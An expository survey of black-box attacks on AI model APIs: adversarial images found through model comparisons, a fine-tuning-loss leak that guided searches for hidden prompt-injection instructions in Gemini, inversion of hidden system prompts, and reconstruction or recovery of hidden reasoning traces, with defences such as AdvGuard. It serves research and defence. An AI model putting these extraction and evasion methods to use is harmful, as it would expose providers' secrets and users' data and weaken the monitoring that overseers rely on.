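In tests on open models, their method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it would rank the altered one as more suspicious 87% of the time. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced the model at one of those eight.

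The method did not work on two endpoints that hid the reasoning trace, because users could never see the first token the model generated. Chauvin and colleagues also excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so their percentages may not hold for the most expensive models.

### Asking for a score

Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 would take only one query. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with questions on general knowledge, school-level maths and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible scores, and its three most common scores made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers.

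GPT-5.2's most frequent score was 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. The measured entropies were between 0.95 and 1.88 bits per score, compared with 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 scores equally often.

The scores still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-5.2 at random, the correct one has the higher score about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. A scale from 0 to 20 made the scores slightly more informative for every model. Unusual ranges such as 0 to 73 did not eliminate the preference for round numbers.

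Steering a search is harder for an attacker than telling right answers from wrong ones, because each step changes the input only slightly. A step might lower the model's actual confidence from 93% to 91%. If the model gives a score of 95 both times, the attacker can't tell that the step helped, and the score works much like a hard label.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, observed this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images and text as input. Its weights are public, so they could compare its answers with its logits. They altered a picture step by step, using the logits to make the model less likely to recognise the object in it, and at each step asked the model how confident it was that the object was there. The logits changed gradually, but nearly all the answers were 0, 5 or 95.

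### Asking for a comparison

Zhang and colleagues got better results when they showed the model two versions of the picture and asked which was less likely to contain the object. The answer carries at most one bit of information, less than some of the scores that Dai and Wang measured. But that bit can be entirely about the small difference between the two pictures, which is lost when the model gives both a score of 95.

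On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the comparisons followed the difference in logits fairly well. The model sometimes chose the new version when it was worse, but only when the two were close. It more often rejected a better one.

Comparisons can also produce a numerical scale. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, and turned many such choices into scores with methods for rating chess players and other competitors. One of these, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each question a strength s and assumes that question i beats question j with probability

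s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If question A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats C in two thirds of comparisons, B is twice as strong as C. A is then six times as strong as C and should beat it 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's accuracy if it could skip the questions it was least confident about, averaged over all possible numbers of skipped questions. Confidence scores from comparing pairs of questions beat directly stated scores by 3.5% on average and scores pooled from repeated replies by 1.7%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pooled scores were slightly better than the comparison scores. These gains are modest, but the questions in each pair were unrelated, whereas an attacker compares two nearly identical inputs.

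### An accept-or-reject search

Zhang and colleagues used comparisons to find adversarial examples. They took 57 photographs from ImageNet that all ten of their target models recognised correctly, and ran the following search on each:

1. Change the colours in a randomly placed square of the current image.
2. Ask the model whether the new image is less likely than the current one to contain the object.
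3. If the model prefers the new image, continue from there. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the model no longer recognises the object or the search has used 1,000 queries.

No colour value could move by more than 32/255, or about 12.5% of its range. Changes of this size are probably visible, although Zhang and colleagues call them imperceptible. In one logged run, the model explained its choice by mentioning a purple square over the fish in the picture.

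Unlike the searches with hard labels, this one starts from the correctly recognised photograph and can make progress while the label stays the same.

Unlike a bisection, the search can recover from wrong answers as it continues. If the model wrongly rejects an improvement, the attacker loses one query and tries another change. If it wrongly accepts a worse image, later improvements can make up for it.

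There is a limit to this tolerance. Suppose every change moves the image one unit towards the goal or one unit away from it, and the model compares correctly 70% of the time. If half of the random changes help, the average progress per query is

0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 units

If only a quarter of them help, it is

0.25 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.3 = −0.05 units

so the search slowly goes backwards, because harmful changes are so common that even a 30% error rate lets too many through.

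The errors on Qwen2.5-VL-72B followed a more favourable pattern. If a model accepts half of the helpful changes but only a tenth of the harmful ones, the search advances by 0.05 units per query even when only a quarter of the changes help. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted harmful changes only when the two images were close, so each mistake set the search back by less than a full unit.

### Asking several times

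Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could repeat each comparison and take a majority vote, although they didn't test this. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote among five answers is right when at least three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 ≈ 0.84

With voting, the search in which a quarter of the changes help now makes progress, about 0.09 units per change, though each change takes five queries. But where half of the changes help, voting wastes queries. Five single comparisons advance that search by 1 unit on average, while a five-way vote advances it by 0.34.

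The errors are often far from independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct answers among N answers, where each is right with probability p and ρ is the average correlation between any two:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, this equals the square of the standard error from the beginning of the section. With ρ = 0.5, five answers reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent answers would, and a hundred only as much as two.

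In an extreme case, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict how survey respondents had voted in a US presidential election, based on descriptions of them. The model made five predictions per person at a temperature of 0.7, and all five agreed for 99.3 to 99.6% of respondents. Since about 15% of the predictions were wrong, taking the majority prediction for each person could correct very few of the errors.

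*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents and found that a vote among three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Varying the conditions between calls improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points on 30 test items but showed no clear benefit on a further 93.

Neither paper tested comparisons between nearly identical images, where a model may well be less consistent. If its answers vary, the attacker can also use how often it gives each one. If the model picks the new image in nine replies out of ten, it probably detects a larger difference than if it picks that image in six.

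Repeating the question doesn't help if the model always picks the same position. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, always chose the first image, even after they swapped the two, so its answers contained no information about the images.

### Results on ten models

The table gives the percentage of the 57 images on which each method succeeded. An attack succeeded if the model answered "no" when asked whether the image contained the object. For the *transfer* attack, Zhang and colleagues prepared the images using three versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, and then showed them to the target model. They also used these images as starting points for the comparison search. The last column shows the results when the search used log-probabilities instead of comparisons.

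| Model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
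| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | not available |

Attacks using only text feedback fooled every model tested on at least some images, including GPT-4o mini on 50.8% and Claude Opus 4 on 26.3%. The sample was small, and the Claude Opus 4 figure represents 15 images, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

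Log-probabilities were usually much more useful than comparisons, raising the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 21.0% to 96.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that access to log-probabilities increased success on all the models they could test, but they report that on Llama 3.2 90B, comparisons succeeded on 28.1% of images and log-probabilities on only 10.5%. They don't explain this result.

The paper also applies comparison feedback to text prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, with success rates that varied widely between models.

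### Do stronger models leak more?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they make better comparisons. The results on the three Qwen models support this. With comparisons, the attack's success rate rose from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. The largest model was the hardest to fool when the attack used log-probabilities, so its higher success rate with comparisons probably came from better feedback rather than from the model being easier to fool in general.

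The other models don't show the same trend. The two Llama models' results differ by one image. Haiku 3.5, the smallest and oldest of the Claude models, was the easiest of them to fool at 45.6%, and Opus 4 was well below it. GPT-5 mini's rate was also lower than GPT-4o mini's.

An attack's success rate depends on how informative the model's comparisons are and how hard the model is to fool. Zhang and colleagues could separate these two factors on Qwen, but not on the Claude models, whose log-probabilities they couldn't see. The 14.0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 3.7 might therefore mean that its comparisons are uninformative or that it recognises altered images well.

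The *targeted* attacks give some support to a weaker claim, that a model needs a certain level of ability before it leaks much. In these tests, the model had to report a particular wrong object and deny that the real one was there. This made the comparison question more complicated, and the search failed on all the Qwen and Llama models. It worked on stronger models and improved results most on GPT-5 mini, from 70.1% to 79.0%.

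### Does feedback beat transfer?

Zhang and colleagues also report improving on transfer attacks by up to 33%, though not with comparisons alone. Transfer alone did better than comparisons alone on all ten models except Claude Haiku 3.5, often by a wide margin. A transfer attack also needs no queries to the target while the attacker prepares the image.

The 33% comes from using both methods on Claude Opus 4. Transfer alone fooled it on 18 of the 57 images and comparisons alone on 15, while comparisons that started from the transferred images fooled it on 37. The separate methods could have fooled it on at most 33 different images, so the combination must have worked on at least four where neither method worked alone. On GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, adding comparisons gained only one image each.

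Transfer depends on how similar the target is to the models the attacker owns. It worked much better on the GPT models than on Claude, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models process images similarly to CLIP. The results for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Opus 4 suggest that feedback from the target matters most when the target lacks that similarity.

### A score from the fine-tuning service

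Several providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. During training, the service reports a *loss*, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. In the standard method, the loss for an example is the log-probability of the desired output with the sign reversed. For the toy spam filter, the loss would be 0.36 if the desired output were "Yes" and 3.36 if it were "Maybe".

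An attacker who can read the loss learns the probabilities of rare outputs, which text replies barely reveal. The model answers "Maybe" only about once in 29 replies, and top-2 access never lists it, but the loss gives its log-probability directly. The loss does the same for a whole passage that the model would almost never write.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya et al., 2025) showed that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini leaked graded information through the training loss it reported. Training normally changes a model, but users could choose settings that made the change negligible, so the reported loss described the original model.

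Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so Labunets and colleagues investigated what it measured by comparing the losses for Gemini's replies to ten open-ended questions with average log-probabilities from Vertex AI, another Google service. They assumed that both services ran the same model. The two matched almost perfectly for long replies. For short replies the loss was noisier, partly because it seemed to include an extra amount that depended on the input. But when they ranked ten small variations of a prompt, the one with the lowest loss was usually among the best by log-probability.

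That was accurate enough to guide an automated search for inputs that made Gemini follow instructions hidden in a document. As with the image search, occasional wrong rankings slowed the search but didn't stop it.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer keep the model practically unchanged or match a reported loss to a single example. Google kept reporting the loss, which developers use to check whether their training is working.

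## Can a hidden prompt be reconstructed from the replies?

A model's reply depends on everything in its prompt, including instructions the customer can't see. *Prompt inversion* uses this dependence to reconstruct the hidden text. Researchers can often use it to recover the gist of a prompt, and sometimes the exact wording of a short one, but they rarely recover a full system prompt word for word.

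### Why prompts leave traces

Two prompts can lead to the same answer. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". The "2" alone doesn't reveal which prompt the user typed, but the model's token probabilities may still differ. For example, the model might give the token "3" a probability of 0.2% after one prompt and 0.1% after the other.

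Morris and colleagues, who described the bisection search for logits, also looked for such differences. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared Llama 2's next-token distributions with and without the swap. The KL divergence between the two distributions shrank towards zero further from the swapped word. But when the researchers stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, some bits still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, so differences among the thousands of unlikely ones barely affect it.

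Almost any change to the input alters some digits in a long calculation, so differing bits don't prove that anyone can read the prompt from them. But the hidden vector behind each distribution is large enough to hold the prompt. A 64-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 has an entropy of at most 958 bits, while the vector's 4,096 entries could hold about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) concluded from tests on GPT-2 that the last layer's hidden vectors are as sensitive as the original text.

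### Training an inverter

Nobody has a formula that turns a distribution back into a prompt, so researchers train a second model, an *inverter*, to do it:

1. The attacker collects many prompts of the kind they expect to find.
2. They run each prompt through the target model and record the output.
3. They train the inverter to produce the prompt when it receives the output.
4. They give the inverter an output whose prompt they don't know.

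Morris and colleagues trained their inverter on 2.33 million prompts and the next-token distributions Llama 2 7B produced for them. The inverter was T5-base, an open model with 222 million parameters that converts one sequence of text into another. T5 takes words as input, not 32,000 probabilities, so they split the list of log-probabilities into 42 pieces and converted each piece into the numerical format of a word. For the chat version of Llama 2, the inverter exactly recovered 23.4% of new prompts from the same collection.

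The inverter also learns what prompts usually look like, which helps it fill gaps but can introduce false details. When the hidden prompt was a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, the inverter produced a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

Exact match gives no credit for a near miss, so researchers also report *token F1*, which measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the real prompt. Suppose the prompt is "You are a polite travel agent" and the inverter produces "You are a travel guide". Counting words as tokens, four of the inverter's five words appear in the prompt (80%), and they cover four of the prompt's six words (67%). Token F1 is the harmonic mean of these two figures, 73%.

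### Several steps of probabilities

The first next-token distribution after a prompt may reveal little about details that matter only later in the reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its inverter the distributions from up to 64 generation steps. To keep the input manageable, it compresses each distribution, which is possible because all the logits come from one much shorter hidden vector.

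In the earlier toy model, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" have logits of a, b and a + b. Subtracting the log-probability of "Maybe" from those of the other two gives −b and −a. These two numbers determine the hidden vector, and therefore the whole distribution, so the attacker loses no information by keeping only them.

In general, for a token i and a reference token r,

log pᵢ − log p_r = (wᵢ − w_r) · v

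where v is the hidden vector and wᵢ and w_r are the tokens' rows in the final matrix. Each difference is a fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the compression is a linear map. For Llama 2 7B, 4,096 suitable differences provide as many equations as there are unknowns. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix, because the same map applies to every training example and the inverter learns from the compressed numbers directly. Nazir and colleagues used 100 tokens more than the minimum, chosen at random, because some tokens' rows may be nearly redundant.

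With a single step, their inverter recovered 27.0% of prompts to the base version of Llama 2, while Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 26.6% from the full distribution, so the compression did not reduce recovery. Adding steps raised exact recovery on Llama 2 Chat from 24.3% with one step to 40.5% with 16 and 51.1% with 64. In one example, the inverter identified the word "afraid" in the prompt only once the reply contained "fear".

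### Ordinary replies

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverter called output2prompt using text alone and only 30,000 prompts. Given 64 replies to each hidden prompt, it recovered 21.1% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly. An inverter that Morris and colleagues had trained on single text replies recovered none. Using 256 replies instead of 64 barely improved output2prompt's results.

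To extract system prompts, Zhang and colleagues asked four ordinary questions, such as a request for short sentences in which the assistant describes itself. They requested 16 items per question, which gave 64 short texts. The questions would not look unusual to the provider.

Ye and colleagues reuse the target model as part of the inverter. They train an *encoder*, which converts a reply into vectors of the kind the target uses internally. The target model, which is left unchanged, then turns these vectors into a prompt. In the first phase of training, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt. In the second, it learns from pairs of replies and prompts. The method matched output2prompt with 20 to 30% of the training data. However, the attacker needs the target's weights, so the method works only on open models, including those that a company also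 offers as a hosted service.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The first three rows use the same collection of prompts, while Ye and colleagues' figures are averages over eight other sets of instructions.

| Method | Output per hidden prompt | Training prompts | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 32,000 log-probabilities | 2.33 million | 23.4% | 75.8% |
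| Nazir and colleagues | About 269,000 log-probabilities, over 64 steps | About 2 million | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text replies | 30,000 | 21.1% | 79.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | One text reply, plus the model's weights | 15,000 per set | 10.4% | 65.9% |

On Ye and colleagues' tests, output2prompt recovered only 4.0% exactly, but it is designed for many replies and has no access to the weights.

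The methods that use probabilities need far more queries. At the rates that Carlini and colleagues measured, obtaining 32,000 log-probabilities takes about 8,000 queries with the reference-token method and 118,000 if the API returns only the chosen token. The 64-step version would take about 67,000 queries in the first case and nearly a million in the second. Nazir and colleagues' compression cuts the queries per step to about an eighth, but their best result uses so many steps that it needs more queries in total than Morris and colleagues' method.

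In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train an inverter to read a reply backwards and predict each preceding token until it has reconstructed the prompt. From a single reply by Qwen3-0.6B, they report an exact-match score of 64.8% and a token F1 of 63.6%. Under the usual definitions, F1 can't be lower than exact match, because every exact match has an F1 of 100%. Their exact-match score must measure something else, so it doesn't belong in the table.

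### The gist and the exact words

When the hidden prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", output2prompt reconstructed it as "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" This reconstruction counts as a failure under exact match, but it is good enough for someone who wants similar answers.

Reconstruction isn't accurate enough for someone who wants a password. Morris and colleagues inserted personal details into prompts for Llama 2 Chat, and their inverter recovered 76 to 84% of countries but less than 2% of surnames. There are few countries to choose from, and a country affects what the model is likely to say next, whereas a surname may hardly affect the reply. None of the inverters in the table has been shown to recover a random string such as an access key, and the low recovery rate for surnames suggests that they would do badly.

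Reconstructed system prompts often capture the gist of the original but rarely its exact wording. Ye and colleagues tested prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from descriptions of real custom chatbots, and recovered two of 500 (0.4%) exactly. GPT-4o, standing in for a human judge, gave the reconstructions a score of 94.2%. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether the original and reconstructed prompts would probably produce similar outputs. It judged that they would for 99% of the synthetic system prompts but only 65.5% of the real ones, from a test set of just 29.

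Researchers often use *cosine similarity* to measure how well a reconstruction preserves the gist of the hidden prompt. It compares the embeddings of the original and reconstructed prompts. The scores are hard to interpret because even poor reconstructions score high. In Morris and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 recovered no prompts exactly and had a token F1 of 25%, yet its cosine similarity was 79 out of 100. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out for this reason.

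A more direct test is to run the reconstructed prompt and compare the new replies with the originals. When Suhail and colleagues did this, the replies had a cosine similarity of 88. But a rival method scored 89 even though its reconstructed prompts shared almost no tokens with the real ones, so similar replies are weak evidence that the real prompt has been recovered.

### Longer prompts, new topics and other models

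Zhang and colleagues trained their system-prompt inverter on prompts of around 200 tokens, and it produced reconstructions of about that length however long the original prompt was. When the prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204. Token F1 was 61.8%, compared with 74.5% for prompts of the training length, while cosine similarity hardly changed, falling from 97.8 to 97.4. The inverter had condensed the long prompts, so it must have dropped some of the instructions.

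Unfamiliar topics can cause a much larger drop. Nazir and colleagues tested the three inverters on coding tasks and on conversation prompts from Anthropic, using output from Llama 2 Chat. The figures are exact-match rates.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Coding tasks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

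The 60.5% is surprising because the inverter did better on coding tasks than on familiar prompts. Extra steps helped especially on these tasks, perhaps because the model restates the task as it answers. On system prompts, the same inverter's token F1 was only 34 to 38%, rising to 44 to 51% after further training on 50 examples. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models less likely to reveal system prompts. System prompts also differ from the instructions the inverter was trained on, which could explain part of the drop.

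The probability methods lose the most accuracy when they are moved to another model. Morris and colleagues' inverter fell from a token F1 of 76% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to 43% on the 70-billion version. Nazir and colleagues applied theirs to Mistral 7B, which has a different vocabulary, by finding the Llama hidden vector that best fitted the probabilities of the tokens the two models share. It reached a token F1 of 38%, compared with 61% for output2prompt on the same model. On GPT-3.5, output2prompt recovered 9.0% of prompts exactly, less than half its rate on the model it was trained for.

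An attacker could avoid this loss by training an inverter on the target itself. This is practical for output2prompt, which needs 100,000 queries to ask four questions of each of 25,000 system prompts. The probability method would require about 134 billion log-probabilities for 2 million prompts with 16 steps each. Nazir and colleagues could run Llama 2 on their own computers, but nobody could collect that many through a commercial API. Their high scores are therefore better evidence of how much information the probabilities contain than of the risk to closed models.

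### Models that repeat their prompts

A model may also repeat its hidden prompt when asked. Morris and colleagues tried about 20 requests for the hidden text. With the best request, the base version of Llama 2 repeated 61.5% of coding prompts exactly, while their inverter recovered 10.5% exactly. They told the chat version not to reveal its prompt, and no request produced an exact copy in any of the three test sets.

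Asking a model to repeat its prompt can reveal the details that an inverter misses, such as names, but only if the model complies. Even then, the attacker may not know whether the text is genuine. *Just Ask* (2026), which studies system prompts in frontier models, addresses this by checking whether repeated attempts and different approaches give consistent results. Consistency is useful evidence, but a model could invent the same plausible prompt each time.

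### Protecting a prompt

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers not treat prompts as secrets. If a password or a customer's details aren't in the prompt, neither inversion nor repetition can reveal them. Leaving them out also protects them if the prompt leaks through the response times of a shared prefix cache.

Developers can also block replies that overlap too much with the prompt. This should catch a model that repeats its instructions word for word. But a reply such as "I help people plan holidays" could pass even if the prompt reads "You are a travel agent", and an inverter can use many such replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that filters therefore don't stop their method, but they didn't test one. A filter may also help an attacker check guesses about the prompt. If the attacker can get the model to write a guessed phrase, a blocked reply suggests that the phrase is in the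 prompt.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate check called PromptKeeper, which examines how likely a reply is and regenerates suspicious ones with a dummy prompt. The researchers' own system, AdvGuard, screens the queries instead. It first classifies each query separately, then looks for chains of similar queries within a session. Across four families of attack, it detected 91 to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. With AdvGuard in place, two automated attack methods recovered an exact prompt in at most 1% of attempts and part of one in at most 9%.

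If attacks are rare, even a 3.4% false-alarm rate means most flagged queries are harmless. Membership inference has the same problem. AdvGuard also assumes attackers don't spread their queries across accounts. It looks for behaviour typical of extraction, so it may find little to detect in the four ordinary questions that output2prompt uses.

Changing how the model samples its replies has helped less. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to 0. This prevents an attacker from estimating probabilities by repeating a query, but later methods that work from text don't need those probabilities. Even at a temperature of 0, an attacker can get varied replies by asking different questions. Ye and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced their inverter's token F1 only from 60% to 55%. Adding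 noise inside the model worked better but made its normal replies worse.

Nazir and colleagues point out that a provider can block their attack by removing logit bias, but some customers use that feature. Returning only the top log-probabilities also makes prompts harder to reconstruct. When Morris and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens in a smaller experiment, their inverter's score for matching phrases fell by almost half, even though those tokens held 98% of the probability on average. With the top ten tokens, the inverter did no better than with only the top one.

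### Checking which prompt a service runs

Customers and regulators may have good reasons to want to see a hidden prompt. For example, a company could instruct its assistant to favour certain products without telling users. Morris and colleagues argue that hidden prompts make language models harder to scrutinise and regulate, and Nazir and colleagues suggest using inversion to detect malicious prompts. Both papers measure how well inverters recover prompts, but neither tests whether an auditor could rely on the result.

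The gist of a prompt may be enough to show that a service has the wrong role or topic. It helps much less in finding one objectionable sentence in a long prompt, because an inverter tends to produce typical text. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user enters the word "CHANGE", and then as a technology forecaster. An auditor who doesn't know the word would recover only the historian role.

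If the company discloses its prompt, the auditor can run it on the same model and compare the output with the service's, which is easier than reconstructing the prompt. A mismatch would be a reason to investigate, although the provider might also have updated the model. Even if the outputs match, the test covers only the questions the auditor asked, so an instruction like the one triggered by "CHANGE" could still go unnoticed.

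## Can hidden reasoning and capabilities be copied from visible output?

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, but the largest providers show customers only the answer and sometimes a summary of the trace. An attacker can train a model to write plausible traces from this visible output, then use them to teach another model. In 2026, researchers were also able to recover what were probably the original traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because all three accepted encrypted reasoning records outside the conversations that produced them.

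### Why providers hide the trace

The main commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs. If the rival's model trains only on the answer "41", it learns the result but not the steps it could have learned from the reasoning trace.

Traces can also contain system prompts, safety policies and customers' private data, or harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that developers train models to keep such information out of their answers but may not want to train the traces in the same way. That training could teach the model to write traces that are no longer useful for monitoring what it is doing.

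A summary of a model's reasoning gives customers some idea of how it reached its answer and gives rivals less to copy than the full trace would. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the median summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had about 592 tokens, and that a typical trace was about four times as long as its summary. They estimated the trace lengths from OpenAI's reasoning-token counts.

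### Writing a trace from the answer

Morris and Shmatikov had earlier built output2prompt, the inverter for hidden prompts, with a different researcher named Zhang. The new method, *trace inversion*, trains a model to write the reasoning that could have led from a question to an answer:

1. The attacker sends public questions to a *surrogate*, a model whose traces anyone can read, and collects its traces and answers.
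2. A second model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the target's summaries.
3. The attacker trains an inverter to write the surrogate's trace when it receives the question, answer and summary.
4. The attacker sends new questions to the target, runs its answers and summaries through the inverter, and trains a *student* on the resulting traces and the target's answers.

For a question x, answer y, summary b and surrogate trace t, the training in step 3 minimises

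−log p(t | x, y, b)

which is small when the inverter gives the surrogate's actual trace a high probability. If the target returns no summary, the attacker trains a separate inverter without b.

In one example, the target model, GPT-5.4 mini, had to find the number k that makes k(1, 2) + (−3, 2) parallel to (10, −4). It answered −1/3 with a short derivation. The inverter expanded this into a long monologue with hesitation, alternatives and a check of the sign, though GPT-5.4 mini's hidden trace may have contained none of these.

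Zhang and colleagues could compare inverted traces with real ones only on a model whose traces are visible, so they used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Their surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The inverted traces were 81% as long as R1's on average, and their token F1, a measure of overlap, was 53%, or 49% without summaries. But an ordinary model asked to write a trace scored 35%, so part of the overlap comes from vocabulary that texts about the same problem share.

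### What the students gained

The researchers then trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on traces inverted from GPT-5.4 mini's replies to 10,000 questions. The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. All inverted traces in the table were made using summaries.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
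|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |

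Training on the raw answers or summaries made both student models worse, so comparing against those models overstates how much inversion helped. On MATH500, Qwen trained on the best inverted traces scored 7.6 points higher than the student trained on answers, but only 4.8 points higher than the untrained model. The gain on JEEBench was much larger, from 28.3% to 43.7%.

R1's own traces gave Qwen the same score, so that larger gain didn't require GPT-5.4 mini. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini perform about equally well on both tests, so an attacker who can already read R1's traces has little reason to reconstruct GPT-5.4 mini's.

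The weak surrogate is a better test of the threat because the target is then far ahead of any model whose traces the attacker can read. Training on the surrogate's own traces cut Qwen's JEEBench score to 19.7%, while training on the inverted traces raised it to 31.6%. GPT-5.4 mini's output must therefore have contributed something that the surrogate lacked. But the weak surrogate itself scores 81.4% on MATH500 and 32.6% on JEEBench, higher than either student trained on these inverted traces, so the attacker would have done better on both tests by using the surrogate directly.

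More queries helped. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500 after training on 15,000 replies from GPT-5.4 mini. The queries cost only about $173 per 10,000. Coding scores improved much less, and Llama's score on a set of programming problems fell from 13.1% to about 10%.

### A useful trace need not be the original

When R1 was the target, Zhang and colleagues could compare students trained on inverted traces with students trained on the real ones. With an inverter trained on other R1 traces, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on the inverted traces and 72.2% after training on the real ones. On JEEBench, Qwen scored higher with the real traces, at 43.7% compared with 37.1%.

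The researchers attribute the cases where inversion did better to dead ends in R1's traces. R1 starts without the answer, so it tries some approaches that fail. The inverter is given the answer and can write a more direct route to it, which may be easier for a student model to imitate.

An attacker therefore doesn't need an accurate reconstruction of the target's reasoning to train a better student model. But inversion can't reliably provide the accurate reconstruction needed to learn how the target reached its answer. If the target guessed the answer and justified it afterwards, the inverter would probably still produce an orderly solution.

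### Recovering the original trace

Some APIs return the full trace in an encrypted record, which the customer sends back with the next request. This lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store it. Panfilov and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted these records in other conversations and from other customers, and that many of their models accepted records produced by a different model. The researchers used this to recover the text without breaking the encryption. They didn't have the key but, as with the padding oracle, they could use a service that did.

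The cryptographer Matthew Green reported in May 2026 that records could be reused outside their original context. According to Green, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications at the time. The later study extended his finding to the recovery of whole traces.

Because the original traces were hidden, the researchers compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually close. This check can reveal a missing passage or a summary in place of the full trace, but not a paraphrase of the right length.

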